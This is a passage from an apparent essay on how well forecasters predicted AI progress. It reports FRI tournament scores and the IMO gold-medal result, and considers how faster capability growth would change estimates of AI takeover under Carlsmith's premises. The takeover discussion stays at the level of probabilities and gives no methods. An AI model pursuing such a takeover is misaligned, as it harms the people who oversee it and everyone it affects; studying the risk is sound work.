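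FRI has also scored the early questions from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Vox's article *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) concluded that everyone had been wrong. But FRI found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the early questions and how worried they were about extinction, so the scores don't show which side to believe about takeover.

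More scores will follow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes FRI's monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses the fifth round, published in February 2026.

These results are a good reason to assume that AI will become more capable, and sooner, than most forecasters expected. That makes the steps that depend mainly on ability, such as earning money or designing a robot, more likely. The results are a much weaker reason to raise the figures for factories, armies or politics, because most of the forecasts Todd scored were about software, mathematics and sales. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Forecasts about factories can also be too optimistic, as Musk's forecast for the Optimus robot was.

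Correcting a sceptic's forecast of AI ability may also change their overall estimate very little. In the review of Carlsmith's report, the superforecasters already gave an 80% chance that people could build the necessary AI by 2070. Raising that to 100% and keeping their other probabilities the same would move their overall estimate from 1% to 1.25%. It would rise further only if faster progress also made the later premises more likely, for instance by giving governments less time to respond.
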